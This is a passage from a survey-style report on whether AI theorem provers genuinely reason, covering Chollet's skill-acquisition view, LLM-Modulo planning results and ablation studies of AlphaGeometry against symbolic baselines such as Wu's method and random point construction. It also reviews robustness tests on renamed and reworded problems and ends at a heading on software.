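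Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the creators of the Logic Theorist, held that the task of intelligence is to avert an exponential explosion of search. Block finds this ambiguous. If it means avoiding the explosion altogether, people may not count as intelligent, because human minds may only postpone it. If postponing it is enough, a lookup machine with some memory-saving tricks might qualify. The same ambiguity applies to the table above, because even with a probability of 9/10 per step, the number of attempts grows exponentially with the length of the proof, though much more slowly.

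### Skill and the cost of acquiring it

The second premise is attractive because it is roughly true of people. Chollet uses chess as an example. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used general abilities to learn it. A machine may have acquired the skill in some other way, so its playing well need not show that it has general abilities. In the 1970s many researchers thought that playing chess well required the whole range of rational thought. Newell listed planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning among the abilities involved. But after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, neither the program nor the knowledge gained in building it carried over to anything except similar board games.

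Designers can give a system almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data, so skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. One system is more intelligent than another if it acquires more skill over a range of tasks from the same built-in knowledge and the same amount of practice. The definition also accounts for how far the test situations differ from the practice.

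In Chollet's formal model, an intelligent system takes in experience and produces a "skill program", a frozen version of its abilities at one task. A trained prover whose parameters no longer change would be a skill program, and his definition of intelligence would apply to the process that produced it. Chollet says that a program that only encodes an engineer's solution is like the ink and paper used to write down a proof.

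The number of attempts measures work done on the problem itself, while Chollet's measure of efficiency counts what the system received beforehand. A prover that needed only five attempts per theorem after training on a hundred million artificial proofs would look efficient by the number of attempts but inefficient by Chollet's measure.

Chollet does not claim that his definition of intelligence is the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence (2024)* accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment (2026)* warns that Chollet's approach, which includes a set of abstract visual puzzles, may measure aptitude for those puzzles rather than intelligence. The argument about provers has a further problem, because someone who needed ten years to learn algebra still reasons when solving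 an equation. So although a prover's inefficient training is evidence against general reasoning, it doesn't rule out purposeful choice within one subject.

### Whose reasoning is it?

Even if something in a combined system chooses steps purposefully, it may not be the language model.

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) gives the model the most modest role. In an LLM-Modulo system, the model guesses a solution, external checkers test it, and the model receives their criticisms and guesses again. The checkers make the system sound, meaning it returns only correct solutions, but it finds a solution only if the model generates a correct one. The paper describes AlphaGeometry as depending on this kind of loop.

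Kambhampati and colleagues draw their evidence from planning. GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 problems about stacking blocks without a worked example. It solved only 1 when the experimenters disguised the names of the actions and objects, which makes no difference to a conventional planning program. When a plan checker returned errors for up to 15 rounds, the success rate reached 82% on the ordinary problems but only about 10% on the disguised ones. Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that the models were probably retrieving approximate plans rather than planning.

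This view explains very well why anyone can trust the output of an unreliable model, but it is weaker at explaining how systems find proofs. Blind enumeration with a kernel is as sound as the best prover, but practically useless. They differ only in the candidates they generate, which this view calls guessing. Similarly, in the planning experiment, the checker was equally reliable on the ordinary and the disguised problems, and the difference in results came from the model's candidates.

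The models in that experiment are also long out of date. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) found that OpenAI's o1 models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering, seemed to be better generators and to benefit more from a checker's feedback, although they remained unreliable on hard problems. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of such models as compiling the checker's signal into the model's parameters. It mentions a dictum attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, that intelligence is shifting the test part of "generate and test" into the generate part. By that standard, a model trained on a kernel's verdicts may have acquired some of the competence that the 2024 framework reserved for the checker.

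In *AlphaGeometry2*, an article on the successor to AlphaGeometry, Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus give more of the credit to the symbolic side. They say the core of the system's reasoning is a symbolic theorem prover of a kind people have been building since the late 1950s. The learned model suggests auxiliary constructions, which overcame a huge obstacle that such provers had faced for decades. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, present AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof as examples of "neuro-symbolic" AI, a common name for such combinations of learned and symbolic methods.

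The best argument for crediting the reasoning to the learned model and symbolic search together is that, on problems that need a new point, neither can produce the proof alone. Asking which part reasons would then be as odd as asking which region of a mathematician's brain proved a theorem.

But it is hard to say what the combination includes. AlphaGeometry2 solved 42 of the 50 olympiad geometry problems set from 2000 to 2024, or 84%, slightly above the 81.8% of an average human gold medalist. People had first translated the problems into its special notation. Automatic translation worked for only 30, so Davis and Marcus put the score of a fully automatic system at 60% at most. If the whole combination gets credit for the solutions, it must include the translators. The notation could not express 6 of the 50 problems, or many easy questions that a good high school student could answer. So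 any reasoning the combination did was limited to a small part of geometry.

The label "neuro-symbolic" can also be too broad to be useful. Belle and Marcus leave open whether a model that runs Python code is neuro-symbolic in the same sense as one that calls a logic solver. If it is, the label covers most AI agents and doesn't show which component did the difficult part.

Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* that the learned model itself reasons. Models like o1 write out steps, test a line of thought, and try another when they find errors. Kempt and Lavie call this "simulated reasoning" and count it as a form of reasoning, although a brittle one that lacks common sense and grounding in experience. For mathematics, their case is strongest when a general-purpose model writes the proof and uses Lean only to check it. The model must then narrow 10¹⁹ possibilities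 to a few thousand, helped only by error messages and the automation inside tactics. Lack of experience of the physical world may also matter less in mathematics, where definitions fully specify the objects.

The main difficulty is that a model may not reach its answer through the steps it writes. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that training typically rewards a correct final answer without ensuring that the steps before it are correct. Writing "aha" is no evidence that a model had a sudden insight. *Beyond Semantics (2025)* similarly argues that intermediate text helps performance without having the meaning readers find in it. A sensible plan written above a Lean proof is therefore weak evidence that the model followed it. This weakens the case for Kempt and Lavie's view but does not refute it, because a model could choose steps purposefully through a process its text does not describe.

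*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing? (2025)* compares a language model to a student who has seen many worked solutions and can solve a new problem in the same format without understanding it. But evidence of pattern matching alone would not distinguish models from people, because *Reasoning as Pattern Matching (2026)* notes that people's performance on logic problems also depends heavily on what the problems are about. The comparison with the student is still useful because it identifies something experimenters can change, which is the format of the problem.

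### Observations that could decide

These views make different predictions about what happens when someone alters the system or the problem.

Experiments that remove a component directly test how much the model contributes. When random or hand-written suggestions replace the model's, the number of attempts should rise towards that of blind search if the model supplies the decisive choices, but only slightly if success depends mostly on the symbolic engine.

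Researchers can distinguish purposeful choice from recall by changing a problem while keeping its logic. Li does this in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers* by renaming the identifiers in a set of Lean exercises. A system that recalls proofs by their familiar words should do worse on the renamed exercises. Altering a hypothesis is a harder test, because the old proof may no longer work.

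Finally, researchers can replace the specialized engine with a general-purpose model. If that model does as well with only a checker, the engine was not essential to the ability. Unlike a geometry engine, the same model can then attempt problems in other domains, so this is also the way to get evidence about general reasoning.

| What changes | If the model mostly recalls and the checker filters | If the combination reasons | If the model reasons |
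|---|---|---|---|
| A component is missing | Without the model, few proofs; without the checker, many errors | Large losses whichever part is missing | Large losses without the model, small ones without the search engine |
| The problem is different | Success falls with distance from familiar proofs | Success holds wherever the formal language and rules apply | Success holds, including in new subjects |
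| A general model replaces the special machinery | Success only near familiar material | Success falls unless the model has an equivalent symbolic tool | Success holds and extends to other domains |

All three comparisons have to keep the number of attempts fixed, because extra attempts can hide a loss of guidance. In the 15-step example, suppose removing a component lowers the probability of the right tactic from 0.5 to 0.4 at each step. The average number of attempts needed then rises from about 33,000 to about 930,000, so an experimenter who allowed the weakened system 28 times as many attempts would find no difference.

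## Which component finds the proof: evidence from olympiad geometry

Olympiad geometry is a good subject for experiments that remove a component, because several groups have tested systems with and without a language model on the same 30 problems. Most of these groups built on AlphaGeometry or compared their systems with it.

### Inside AlphaGeometry

AlphaGeometry takes problems written in a small formal language about points, with statements such as "AB = CD" or "A, B and C lie on one line". Its deduction engine has two parts. The first has a fixed list of rules of the form "if P₁, …, Pₖ, then Q", such as "if A, B, P and Q lie on a circle, then ∠APB = ∠AQB". The engine applies every rule wherever it fits until it can derive nothing new.

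The second part does algebra. Each line gets a variable for its direction, and the angle between two lines is the difference of their directions, so an equality of angles becomes a linear equation a − b = c − d. An equality of length ratios also becomes linear after taking logarithms, since AB/CD = EF/GH means log AB − log CD = log EF − log GH. The engine collects these equations in a matrix and uses Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous linear equations, to find the equalities that follow. For example, if four lengths satisfy a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d, then a + c equals both 2b and 2d, so b = d. Each part uses the facts the other finds, and the engine continues without making any choices until neither part adds a fact, usually within seconds or minutes.

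Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, illustrate the whole system with the isosceles triangle from the beginning of this report:

1. The engine starts from AB = AC and stops without reaching the goal, ∠ABC = ∠BCA.
2. The language model reads the problem and writes one construction: M is the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine now has two more facts, BM = MC and that B, M and C lie on one line.
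4. As in the schoolbook proof, the triangles ABM and ACM now have equal sides, so the angles at B and C are equal.

Everything after step 2 is mechanical. Whether a proof needs M depends on the engine's rules. An engine that could compare a triangle with its mirror image would match ABC with ACB and finish the proof without a new point. The model therefore has to learn what helps this particular engine.

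Harder problems may need several constructions. The search then runs for up to 16 rounds. In each round, the model proposes 32 continuations for each of up to 512 partial solutions, for a maximum of 16,384 proposals.

The model learned from artificial problems because few human proofs exist in AlphaGeometry's language. A program draws a random figure, and the engine derives every fact it can from it. A traceback algorithm then finds the premises and steps that each fact depends on. Some of those premises may concern points that aren't needed to state the fact. For example, the derivation that line HA is perpendicular to BC also uses two points, D and E. The program moves D and E from the problem to the solution, so the model has to learn to supply them. This process gave Trinh and colleagues 100 million distinct theorems, of which 9 million had auxiliary constructions such as D and E. None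 of the 100 million was among the 30 test problems.

On a problem from 2004, AlphaGeometry proved a more general theorem than the one it was given. This result also came from the traceback algorithm rather than the language model. The algorithm identified a premise that the proof never used.

### Removing the model

The 30 test problems are those from the International Mathematical Olympiad since 2000 that AlphaGeometry's language can express. An average gold medalist would solve about 25.9 of them. Trinh and colleagues tested these combinations:

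| System | Solved (of 30) |
|---|---|
| Deduction rules only | 7 |
| Deduction rules with hand-written heuristics for adding points | 9 |
| Full engine (rules and algebra) | 14 |
| Full engine with points proposed by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Full engine with hand-written heuristics | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry, model trained only on proofs with auxiliary constructions | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry, model without the final training on such proofs | 23 |
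| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The model adds 11 problems to the engine's 14, more than any other addition. But the algebra, which involves no learning, doubles the score of the rules. A component's value also depends on the others. For example, hand-written heuristics add two problems to the rules alone and four to the full engine.

*Euclid-Omni* (Li, Bi and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent engine that also depends on combining deduction with algebra. It solves 16 of the 30 problems, but none if either half is missing, so the 16 can't sensibly be divided between the two halves.

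Li and colleagues then trained a model on 100,000 artificial problems to propose constructions, and the score rose to 22. AlphaGeometry solved 21 when Trinh and colleagues trained it on 20 million. Li and colleagues used far less geometry data, but their model had already learned from a great deal of mathematical text, whereas AlphaGeometry's much smaller model was trained from scratch. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, general-purpose models without special training, raised the score only from 16 to 17. Both are now old, but the result is consistent with Trinh and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 added only one problem.

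These results suggest that the trained model has a skill that the engine, hand-written rules and older general-purpose models lack. But this conclusion depends on which alternatives the experimenters tried, and later experiments found much better alternatives.

### Algebra without new points

Wen-Tsun Wu's method, published in 1978, translates the hypotheses and the conclusion of a problem into polynomial equations in the coordinates of the points. A fixed series of algebraic steps then determines whether the conclusion follows.

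For the isosceles triangle, put B at (0, 0), C at (u, 0) and A at (x, y). The hypothesis AB = AC says that h = 0, where

h = (x² + y²) − ((x − u)² + y²) = u(2x − u).

The angles at B and C have tangents y/x and y/(u − x), so the conclusion says that g = 0, where

g = y(u − x) − yx = y(u − 2x).

Multiplying out shows that u · g = −y · h. If h = 0, then g = 0 too, unless u = 0, which would mean that B and C are the same point. Wu's method finds such exceptions automatically. No midpoint appears in the proof.

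Trinh and colleagues reported that Wu's method solved 10 of the 30 problems. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, repeated the test with the same geometry software, JGEX. They translated the problems into its format by hand and solved 15, although JGEX could not express four of the 30. On a laptop, 14 of the 15 took less than five seconds each. When the method failed, it usually ran out of memory within five minutes.

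Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's engine together solved 21 problems without any neural network, counting a problem as solved if either program solved it. Wu's method and the full AlphaGeometry together solved 27, because Wu's method solved two of the five problems that AlphaGeometry had missed. One of these was Problem 3 from 2021, which Wu's method could solve by routine calculation. *GenesisGeo* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaGeometry2 needed more than ten auxiliary points for the same problem.

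A program can therefore solve half of the test set without making any purposeful choices, but its proofs are very hard for people to read.

### Random points and numerical heuristics

Wu's method bypasses the language model's task of choosing points to add to the diagram. A more direct test of the model is to keep that task but replace the model with another way of choosing points. Duan, Liang and colleagues ran this test in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (December 2025). They wrote an engine about 20 times as fast as AlphaGeometry's and gave it up to 4,096 attempts per problem, each with several added points. When the program chose the points at random, it solved 25 of the 30 problems, the same as AlphaGeometry's published score.

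Their system HAGeo, which also has no neural network, solved 28. It assigns coordinates to the figure and calculates where simple constructions would fall, such as midpoints, reflections, feet of perpendiculars and intersections. If such a point lies on another line or circle, it becomes a candidate. For example, the midpoint of A and H might lie on the circle through L, M and N. In each attempt, HAGeo adds up to six randomly chosen candidates and runs the engine. It also solved the olympiad geometry problems from 2024 and 2025 within 20 seconds each.

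A rough count shows why random choice can do so well. Ten points in general position have 45 midpoints, 90 reflections of one point in another, 360 feet of perpendiculars and 630 new intersections of lines, for a total of 1,125 simple candidates. Suppose each attempt adds six of these at random. If one particular point makes the proof possible, at least one of 4,096 attempts will almost certainly include it. If the proof needs a particular pair, the chance that some attempt includes both points is about 9%, and for a particular set of three it is about 1 in 2,900. Useless points slow the engine but don't invalidate a proof. Problems often have more than one solution, which improves the odds further.

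Duan and colleagues also report that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 published proofs, for Problem 1 from 2020, is wrong. Its ninth step assumes that points M, N and E lie on one line, which no earlier step proves. They suspect a programming error. AlphaGeometry has no separate kernel like Lean's, so the same engine finds and checks each proof, as in the Logic Theorist. Duan and colleagues had an olympiad gold medalist check HAGeo's proofs by hand.

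Thirty problems are too few to distinguish systems that differ by two or three, and these are also fairly easy. On a scale from 1 to 7 based on users' ratings on a Chinese mathematics platform, their average difficulty is 2.85. Duan and colleagues therefore collected 409 olympiad-level problems with an average of 3.47:

| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random points, 2,048 attempts | HAGeo, 2,048 attempts | HAGeo, 8,192 attempts |
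|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 161 | 118 | 127 | 141 | 149 |
| 3 to 4 | 112 | 44 | 62 | 87 | 93 |
| 4 to 5 | 71 | 13 | 13 | 29 | 36 |
| 5 to 6 | 43 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 6 to 7 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| All | 409 | 177 | 204 | 263 | 287 |

Adding random points does at least as well as AlphaGeometry at every difficulty level. But even HAGeo, with 8,192 attempts, solves only 9 of the 65 problems rated 5 or higher. This is what we would expect if harder problems need several well-chosen points together.

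The comparison with AlphaGeometry is not quite fair, because more than the source of the points changed. To fit the test on one 64-core machine, Duan and colleagues let AlphaGeometry keep only 16 partial solutions in each round, instead of the original 512. AlphaGeometry also used its own engine, which took 43 seconds on average for one run on the 30 problems, while Duan and colleagues' engine took less than 2. Since they stopped every run after 60 seconds, AlphaGeometry probably missed some proofs that it would have finished with more time. Zhu and colleagues chose other settings, left out five of the problems and measured AlphaGeometry at 112 instead of 177.

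### The same engine with different sources of points

Zhu and colleagues come closest to changing only the source of the auxiliary points. They tested their engine alone, then with HAGeo-style heuristics, and then with a trained model called GenesisGeo. Their tests include an additional set of 95 olympiad problems.

| Test set | Engine alone | With heuristics, 8,192 attempts | With trained model |
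|---|---|---|---|
| 30 problems | 16 | 26 | 29 |
| 95 problems | 2 | 59 | 63 |
| 409 problems | 103 | 270 | 278 |

Almost none of the 95 problems can be solved without new points, but the model's points are only slightly better than those from the heuristics. The model has this small lead only when it is given a picture of the figure. A version trained only on text solved 59 and 270 problems on the two larger sets, exactly as many as the heuristics. Zhu and colleagues warn that the search budgets are not directly comparable, since one counts runs of the engine and the other limits a tree of proposals. With equal computing time, the lead of four to eight problems could therefore be larger or smaller.

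The strongest evidence that learned proposals help comes from a system called TongGeometry. *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) reports its results on 225 olympiad problems. The engine solves 101 alone and 177 with a model that proposes constructions. Adding a second model, which estimates how many steps remain, raises the total to 183. AlphaGeometry's model adds only 28 problems to the 74 that its engine solves, so a better model can contribute far more than AlphaGeometry's did.

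Zhang and colleagues did not try random points or numerical heuristics on these problems, so the 76 additional problems solved with the first model show that adding points helps, but not how much of the gain comes from learning. The 225 test problems also come from the collection whose statistics guided the generation of TongGeometry's training problems, so they indirectly helped the system even though they were not in its training data.

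### AlphaGeometry2

AlphaGeometry2 changed nearly every component of its predecessor at once. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh et al., 2025) describes the changes. The formal language was extended to moving points and more kinds of equations, which increased its coverage of olympiad geometry from 66% to 88%. On a benchmark of 25 problems, the new symbolic engine took 3.4 seconds, compared with almost 20 minutes for the old one. The training set grew to about 300 million theorems, half of them with auxiliary constructions. Several differently trained models, based on Google's Gemini, search in parallel and share the facts they prove. The models also receive a list of what the engine has deduced and what it could deduce if the goal were true.

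The engine can also now handle two points that may turn out to be the same. Suppose lines a and b meet at X, and the goal is to prove that X lies on a circle. The model can propose a new point X′ where line a meets the circle. If the engine then proves that X′ lies on b, then X′ = X, so X is on the circle. The proposal and the new deduction rule would each be of little use without the other.

The full system solves 42 of the 50 olympiad problems, while the engine alone solves 16. The full system also solves all 30 of the original test problems. These totals don't show how much of the gain over AlphaGeometry came from the better models, because so much changed at once. In a smaller experiment, one model with the engine solved 27 of the 50 after only 250 training steps, so a model evidently needs little training to propose points that are good enough for many problems. This agrees with the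 results Duan and colleagues got without any training.

The models train on whole proofs, although the system normally uses only their auxiliary constructions. Chervonyi and colleagues therefore tested whether the models could prove problems without the engine. They had the models write 32 full proofs of each olympiad problem, then checked each step separately by giving the engine that step's premises and the single rule it cited. The models made almost no grammatical errors, and most steps were verified or "correct but unverified". Small and large models did about equally well.

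The appendix on this test states that the models cannot produce complete proofs without further tuning, although the paper's conclusion describes them as "quite capable" of generating full proofs. Valid steps need not lead to the goal, so the test is evidence of valid inference, which the engine can also perform, but provides little evidence about purposeful choice.

InternGeometry, a newer agent built on a general reasoning model, gives the language model a larger role. In *Achieving Olympia-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2026) attribute the continued dominance of specialized systems to weak heuristics for auxiliary constructions. They report that their agent solves 44 of the 50 problems after training on 13,000 examples. That is 0.004% of AlphaGeometry2's training data, although the count leaves out what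 the underlying model had already learned.

### What a cheap substitute can reveal

Removing a component shows whether a system needs it, given the other components and the computing time. These systems need the engine. Without one, OpenAI's o1 model solved none of the 50 problems in the comparison by Chervonyi and colleagues. Most of the harder problems also require some source of new points. But a score of 25 out of 30 does not show that this source has learned anything, because choosing points at random with a fast engine achieves the same score.

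An equal score doesn't show that AlphaGeometry's model also chooses at random, because two components can achieve the same score in completely different ways. Wu's method and AlphaGeometry, for example, both prove the theorem about the isosceles triangle, but only Wu's method works with polynomials. Researchers need evidence about the model's choices themselves to learn how it makes them.

Chervonyi and colleagues tested their models on 26 olympiad problems that require auxiliary constructions. When a model gave only its most probable answer, with no search, it solved 2 of them. With 32 varied answers it solved 9, or 35%. By the rough count above, 32 random single points would include one particular point only about 3% of the time. The comparison is loose, because a problem may have several suitable points and the model may propose more than one in an answer. Still, the model seems to choose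 much better than chance, and random guessing can match it only when the search is large enough.

The length of a proof is another clue. For Problem 6 from 2008, AlphaGeometry2 added 13 points, while Zhu and colleagues found a proof that added two during the development of GenesisGeo. A system that regularly needs few points is probably selecting them well, but the total number of solved problems doesn't reflect this difference.

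Both clues are consistent with either purposeful choice or recall. A model trained on 300 million theorems may have met many similar figures, and may propose a midpoint because midpoints usually help in figures of that kind. A result from Trinh and colleagues suggests that the model learns something about what the engine can do. AlphaGeometry solved 25 problems when its model had first trained on all the proofs, most of which contain only the engine's deductions. It solved 21 when the model had trained only on proofs with auxiliary constructions. But the second model also had far less training, which could explain the difference just as well.

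### Symbolic search outside geometry

Substitutes for a learned model that need little compute may work unusually well in plane geometry, because its useful constructions come from a short list and the engine quickly determines whether a new point is enough to complete the proof. Plane geometry also has its own formal languages and engines. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, the paper on AlphaProof, explains that gaps in Mathlib at the time made many olympiad geometry questions impractical even to state in Lean.

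*Symbolic Search Is Not Exhausted* (Xu, October 2026) reports a test in other areas of mathematics. Its system, ViaLean, searches for Lean proofs and can run without a language model. Xu evaluated it on miniF2F, a standard collection whose test set has 244 formal problems, many from school competitions.

ViaLean keeps a graph of all the proof states it has reached. If two sequences of tactics lead to the same state, it merges them and reuses any work done there. It also divides moves into families, such as rewriting, splitting into cases and arguing by contradiction, and takes one from each family in turn. Without this rule, 200 possible rewrites could crowd out three useful case splits. ViaLean looks a few steps ahead before committing to a move. It also tries to assemble proofs directly from the available hypotheses, and passes simple goals to Mathlib's tactics.

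With no model, ViaLean solved 122 problems, exactly half. An early symbolic search in Lean had solved 18.0%, and `grind`, a more recent general-purpose Lean tactic, 32.4%. ViaLean's result also equals the 50.0% that Xu cites for DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a specialised prover, with 32 attempts per problem. Xu counts ViaLean's result as a single attempt, but that attempt can explore many states and moves, so the two systems were not compared on the same amount of work.

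So the finding from geometry partly holds in other areas of mathematics. A good symbolic program can match some learned provers there, and researchers who compare a new model with a weak symbolic baseline will overrate the model. But Xu also lists learned provers that do better, including HunyuanProver at 68.4%. No symbolic program in Xu's comparison comes close to that, whereas in geometry HAGeo beat the original AlphaGeometry.

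Xu does not report how ViaLean performs without each of its mechanisms, though the software includes a way to test this. It is therefore unclear whether the graph, the balanced choice of moves or Mathlib's tactics account for most of the 122. When ViaLean uses a model, the model can propose helper lemmas and specific expressions that a goal requires, such as `s + t` in the proof about even numbers. The design suggests that this is where a model is hardest to replace. These expressions play the same role as auxiliary points in geometry, but there is no short list from which to draw them at random.

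## Whether proving skill carries over to changed problems and other domains

The geometry experiments could not separate purposeful choice from recall. Another approach is to change the problems and measure how much of the skill survives. A competence is narrow if small changes between training and test destroy it, and general to the extent that it survives large ones. Suppose a system has learned to prove in Lean that the sum of two even integers is even:

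| What changes | Example of a changed test |
|---|---|
| Wording | Prove that a + b leaves no remainder on division by 2 |
| Names | Prove the same theorem with `Even` renamed `Qz7` |
| Format | Write the proof in a different formal language |
| Subject | Prove a theorem about triangles |
| Kind of task | Find the flaw in a legal argument |

A system that passes such a test may have transferred what it learned elsewhere, or it may have been trained on the changed material too. A general-purpose model that proves theorems and repairs programs has been trained on a great deal of both, so its ability to do both is not evidence of transfer on its own.

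### Wording and names

Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) collected 321 undergraduate and graduate problems from 13 areas of mathematics in *MathAdv*. For 30 of them, experts wrote a second version that looks different but requires the same reasoning. One original problem is to prove that the weighted averages of the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1) fill the triangle given by x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 and x/2 + y ≤ 1. The new version is to prove that this triangle is the smallest convex set containing the three points.

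| System | Proved only the original | Proved only the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 6 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, after reinforcement learning | 4 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 1 |
| InternLM2-Math-Plus | 2 | 2 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that provers depend on how a problem is presented, but the counts support this only weakly. If the two versions were equally hard, a 6 to 0 split in either direction would occur by chance about 3% of the time, but a split at least as uneven as 4 to 2 would occur about 69% of the time. The new versions may also be harder in Lean. In the example, a prover has to connect "smallest convex set" with weighted averages before it can start on the original argument.

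Li's obfuscated Natural Number Game changes only the names. The original game builds up arithmetic from Peano's axioms, a few basic rules about zero and the operation of adding one. Its 68 theorems need neither Mathlib nor powerful tactics such as `ring`. Li's program scrambled the names of definitions, operators, axioms and theorems, replacing each character with probability

P = λ^2.5,

where the noise level λ took six values from 0 to 1. At λ = 0.4 the program replaced about one character in ten, and at λ = 1 it replaced all of them. Five models attempted every theorem five times at each level.

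Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o lost accuracy as the names became unreadable. Li found no statistically significant change for DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 or the specialised prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2. All five models took longer to answer. Partly scrambled names sometimes did more harm than completely random ones, perhaps because a half-readable name suggests the wrong meaning.

This is decent evidence that the three robust models were not relying on familiar words. But Li's test could have missed a small drop in performance. If names had no effect, a difference as large as GPT-5's would arise by chance about 9% of the time, which is not far from the usual 5% threshold. Renaming also preserves the structure of the theory, so a model could recognize an object with a "next" operation as the natural numbers and recall the proofs from there. Li acknowledges this possibility and reports that no model mentioned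 Peano arithmetic in its written plans, which is weak evidence against it.

### A different format

Success in Lean depends partly on knowing Mathlib. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tests 24 models released since late 2024 on ProofGrid, a benchmark that does not require this knowledge. ProofGrid uses abstract symbols with no subject matter and a proof language simple enough to explain in a short prompt. Its 15 tasks include writing proofs, checking them and filling in missing steps.

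Three of these models score similarly on MATH 500, a collection of competition problems graded by final answer. GPT-4.1 gets 87.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 91% and DeepSeek 3.1 91.5%. When they have to write proofs in simple propositional logic, they score 35%, 94% and 49% respectively. The models therefore differ far more in constructing arguments in an unfamiliar notation than in solving familiar mathematics problems.

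Arkoudas and Batzoglou's checker tolerates small slips in notation and reports the first substantive error. Using it, they found that models often choose a good overall strategy but carry out individual steps unreliably. The models also write inferences that they reject when asked about them separately. For example, a model might infer "p" from "p or q" in the middle of a proof, yet correctly answer that p does not follow when asked only about that step. A kernel would reject such a proof, but in a subject without a checker the error could go unnoticed.

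Yuan and colleagues found a different mismatch, between understanding a formal statement and predicting whether Lean will accept it. Their small experiment used "junk theorems", odd statements that Lean accepts only because of its conventions, such as giving an empty list a first element of 0. They asked models what each piece of code meant and whether it would compile. GPT-5.5 got full marks for its explanations, but in only 58% of cases did it correctly predict that the code would compile. DeepSeek-V4-Pro explained the code almost as well but was right about compilation in only 4% of cases.

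The main part of MathAdv compares formal and informal skill on the same mathematics. Alongside the Lean problems, it includes 81 questions that ask for a final answer and 293 multiple-choice questions about which theorem or idea would help most.

| Model | Lean proofs | Final answers | Choice of theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 10.6% | 4.9% | 21.2% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, after reinforcement learning | 11.3% | 37.0% | 33.9% |
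| InternLM2-Math-Plus | 13.1% | 39.5% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.3% | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.6% | 64.2% | 82.9% |

Goedel-Prover-SFT (an early version of Goedel-Prover) and GPT-5.4 have the same score in Lean, each with 32 attempts per problem. Outside Lean, GPT-5.4 solves 13 times as many of the final-answer problems. Goedel-Prover-SFT scores 21% on multiple choice, which is about what guessing would achieve if every question had five options, as the published example does. This comparison is the clearest evidence in MathAdv that a formal-proof score does not measure mathematical reasoning in general.

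Some of Goedel-Prover-SFT's failures may come from losing the ability to follow ordinary instructions rather than from lacking mathematical knowledge. Still, a hint naming the right theorem also reduced its success in Lean, while similar hints helped DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-R1. The specialised prover could not combine what it had learned about Lean proofs with advice in plain English.

GPT-5.4 scored low in Lean, but it received no error messages from Lean and could use at most 8,192 tokens per attempt. Newer general-purpose models have also proved new theorems, so GPT-5.4's score does not show what general-purpose models can now do.

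### Other areas of mathematics

The strongest system in MathAdv's main comparison was Goedel-Prover-V2, a newer specialised prover that can revise failed proofs. It proved 7 of 10 problems in number theory and 13 of 20 in linear algebra, but only 3 of 24 in geometry and none in topology. Yuan and colleagues suggest that its training favoured competition-style mathematics. Gaps in Mathlib could also contribute, since GPT-5.4 chose the right theorem for 86% of the topology questions but proved none of the topology problems in Lean.

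*Euclean* (2026) provides a much larger test in geometry. Its pipeline used a language model to translate 177,597 geometry problems into Lean using only Mathlib's standard definitions. The 8-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover-V2, with no extra training in geometry, proved 13.6% of them in one attempt each. After training on its own successful proofs, it proved 15.1%. On 768 separate competition problems, its score rose from 6.9% to 7.7%, a gain of six problems.

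The gain on the large set is too big to be random variation, because two runs of the original model differed by only 0.04 percentage points. The trained model solved 5,635 problems that the original had missed, but it also failed on 2,988 that the original had solved.

These percentages understate the prover's skill because many of the formal statements are wrong. For example, "P lies on BC" can mean the line or only the segment between B and C, and a triangle needs an explicit condition that its corners do not lie on one line. Expert annotators checked the first translations of 180 of the harder competition problems and found only 49% faithful. In another check, a stronger prover called Aristotle tried 100 random problems, proving 25 and leaving 19 undecided. The remaining 56 were false or trivial because of translation errors. A perfect prover would therefore score well below 100%. These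 figures are not enough to calculate Goedel-Prover-V2's success rate on the sound problems, because some of its successes may be among the trivial ones.

The change from contest problems to research projects is also large. A research project in Lean may have tens of thousands of lines and its own definitions, which a prover has to use correctly. *Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization* (Khaitan, 2026) drew on 832 such projects. Training a model on Lean code written inside projects raised the share of complete proofs from 11% to 20%, and the share of formal statements that agreed with the project's own version from 30% to 39%. The model's earlier training had therefore not supplied everything it needed for this setting.

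### From theorems to software

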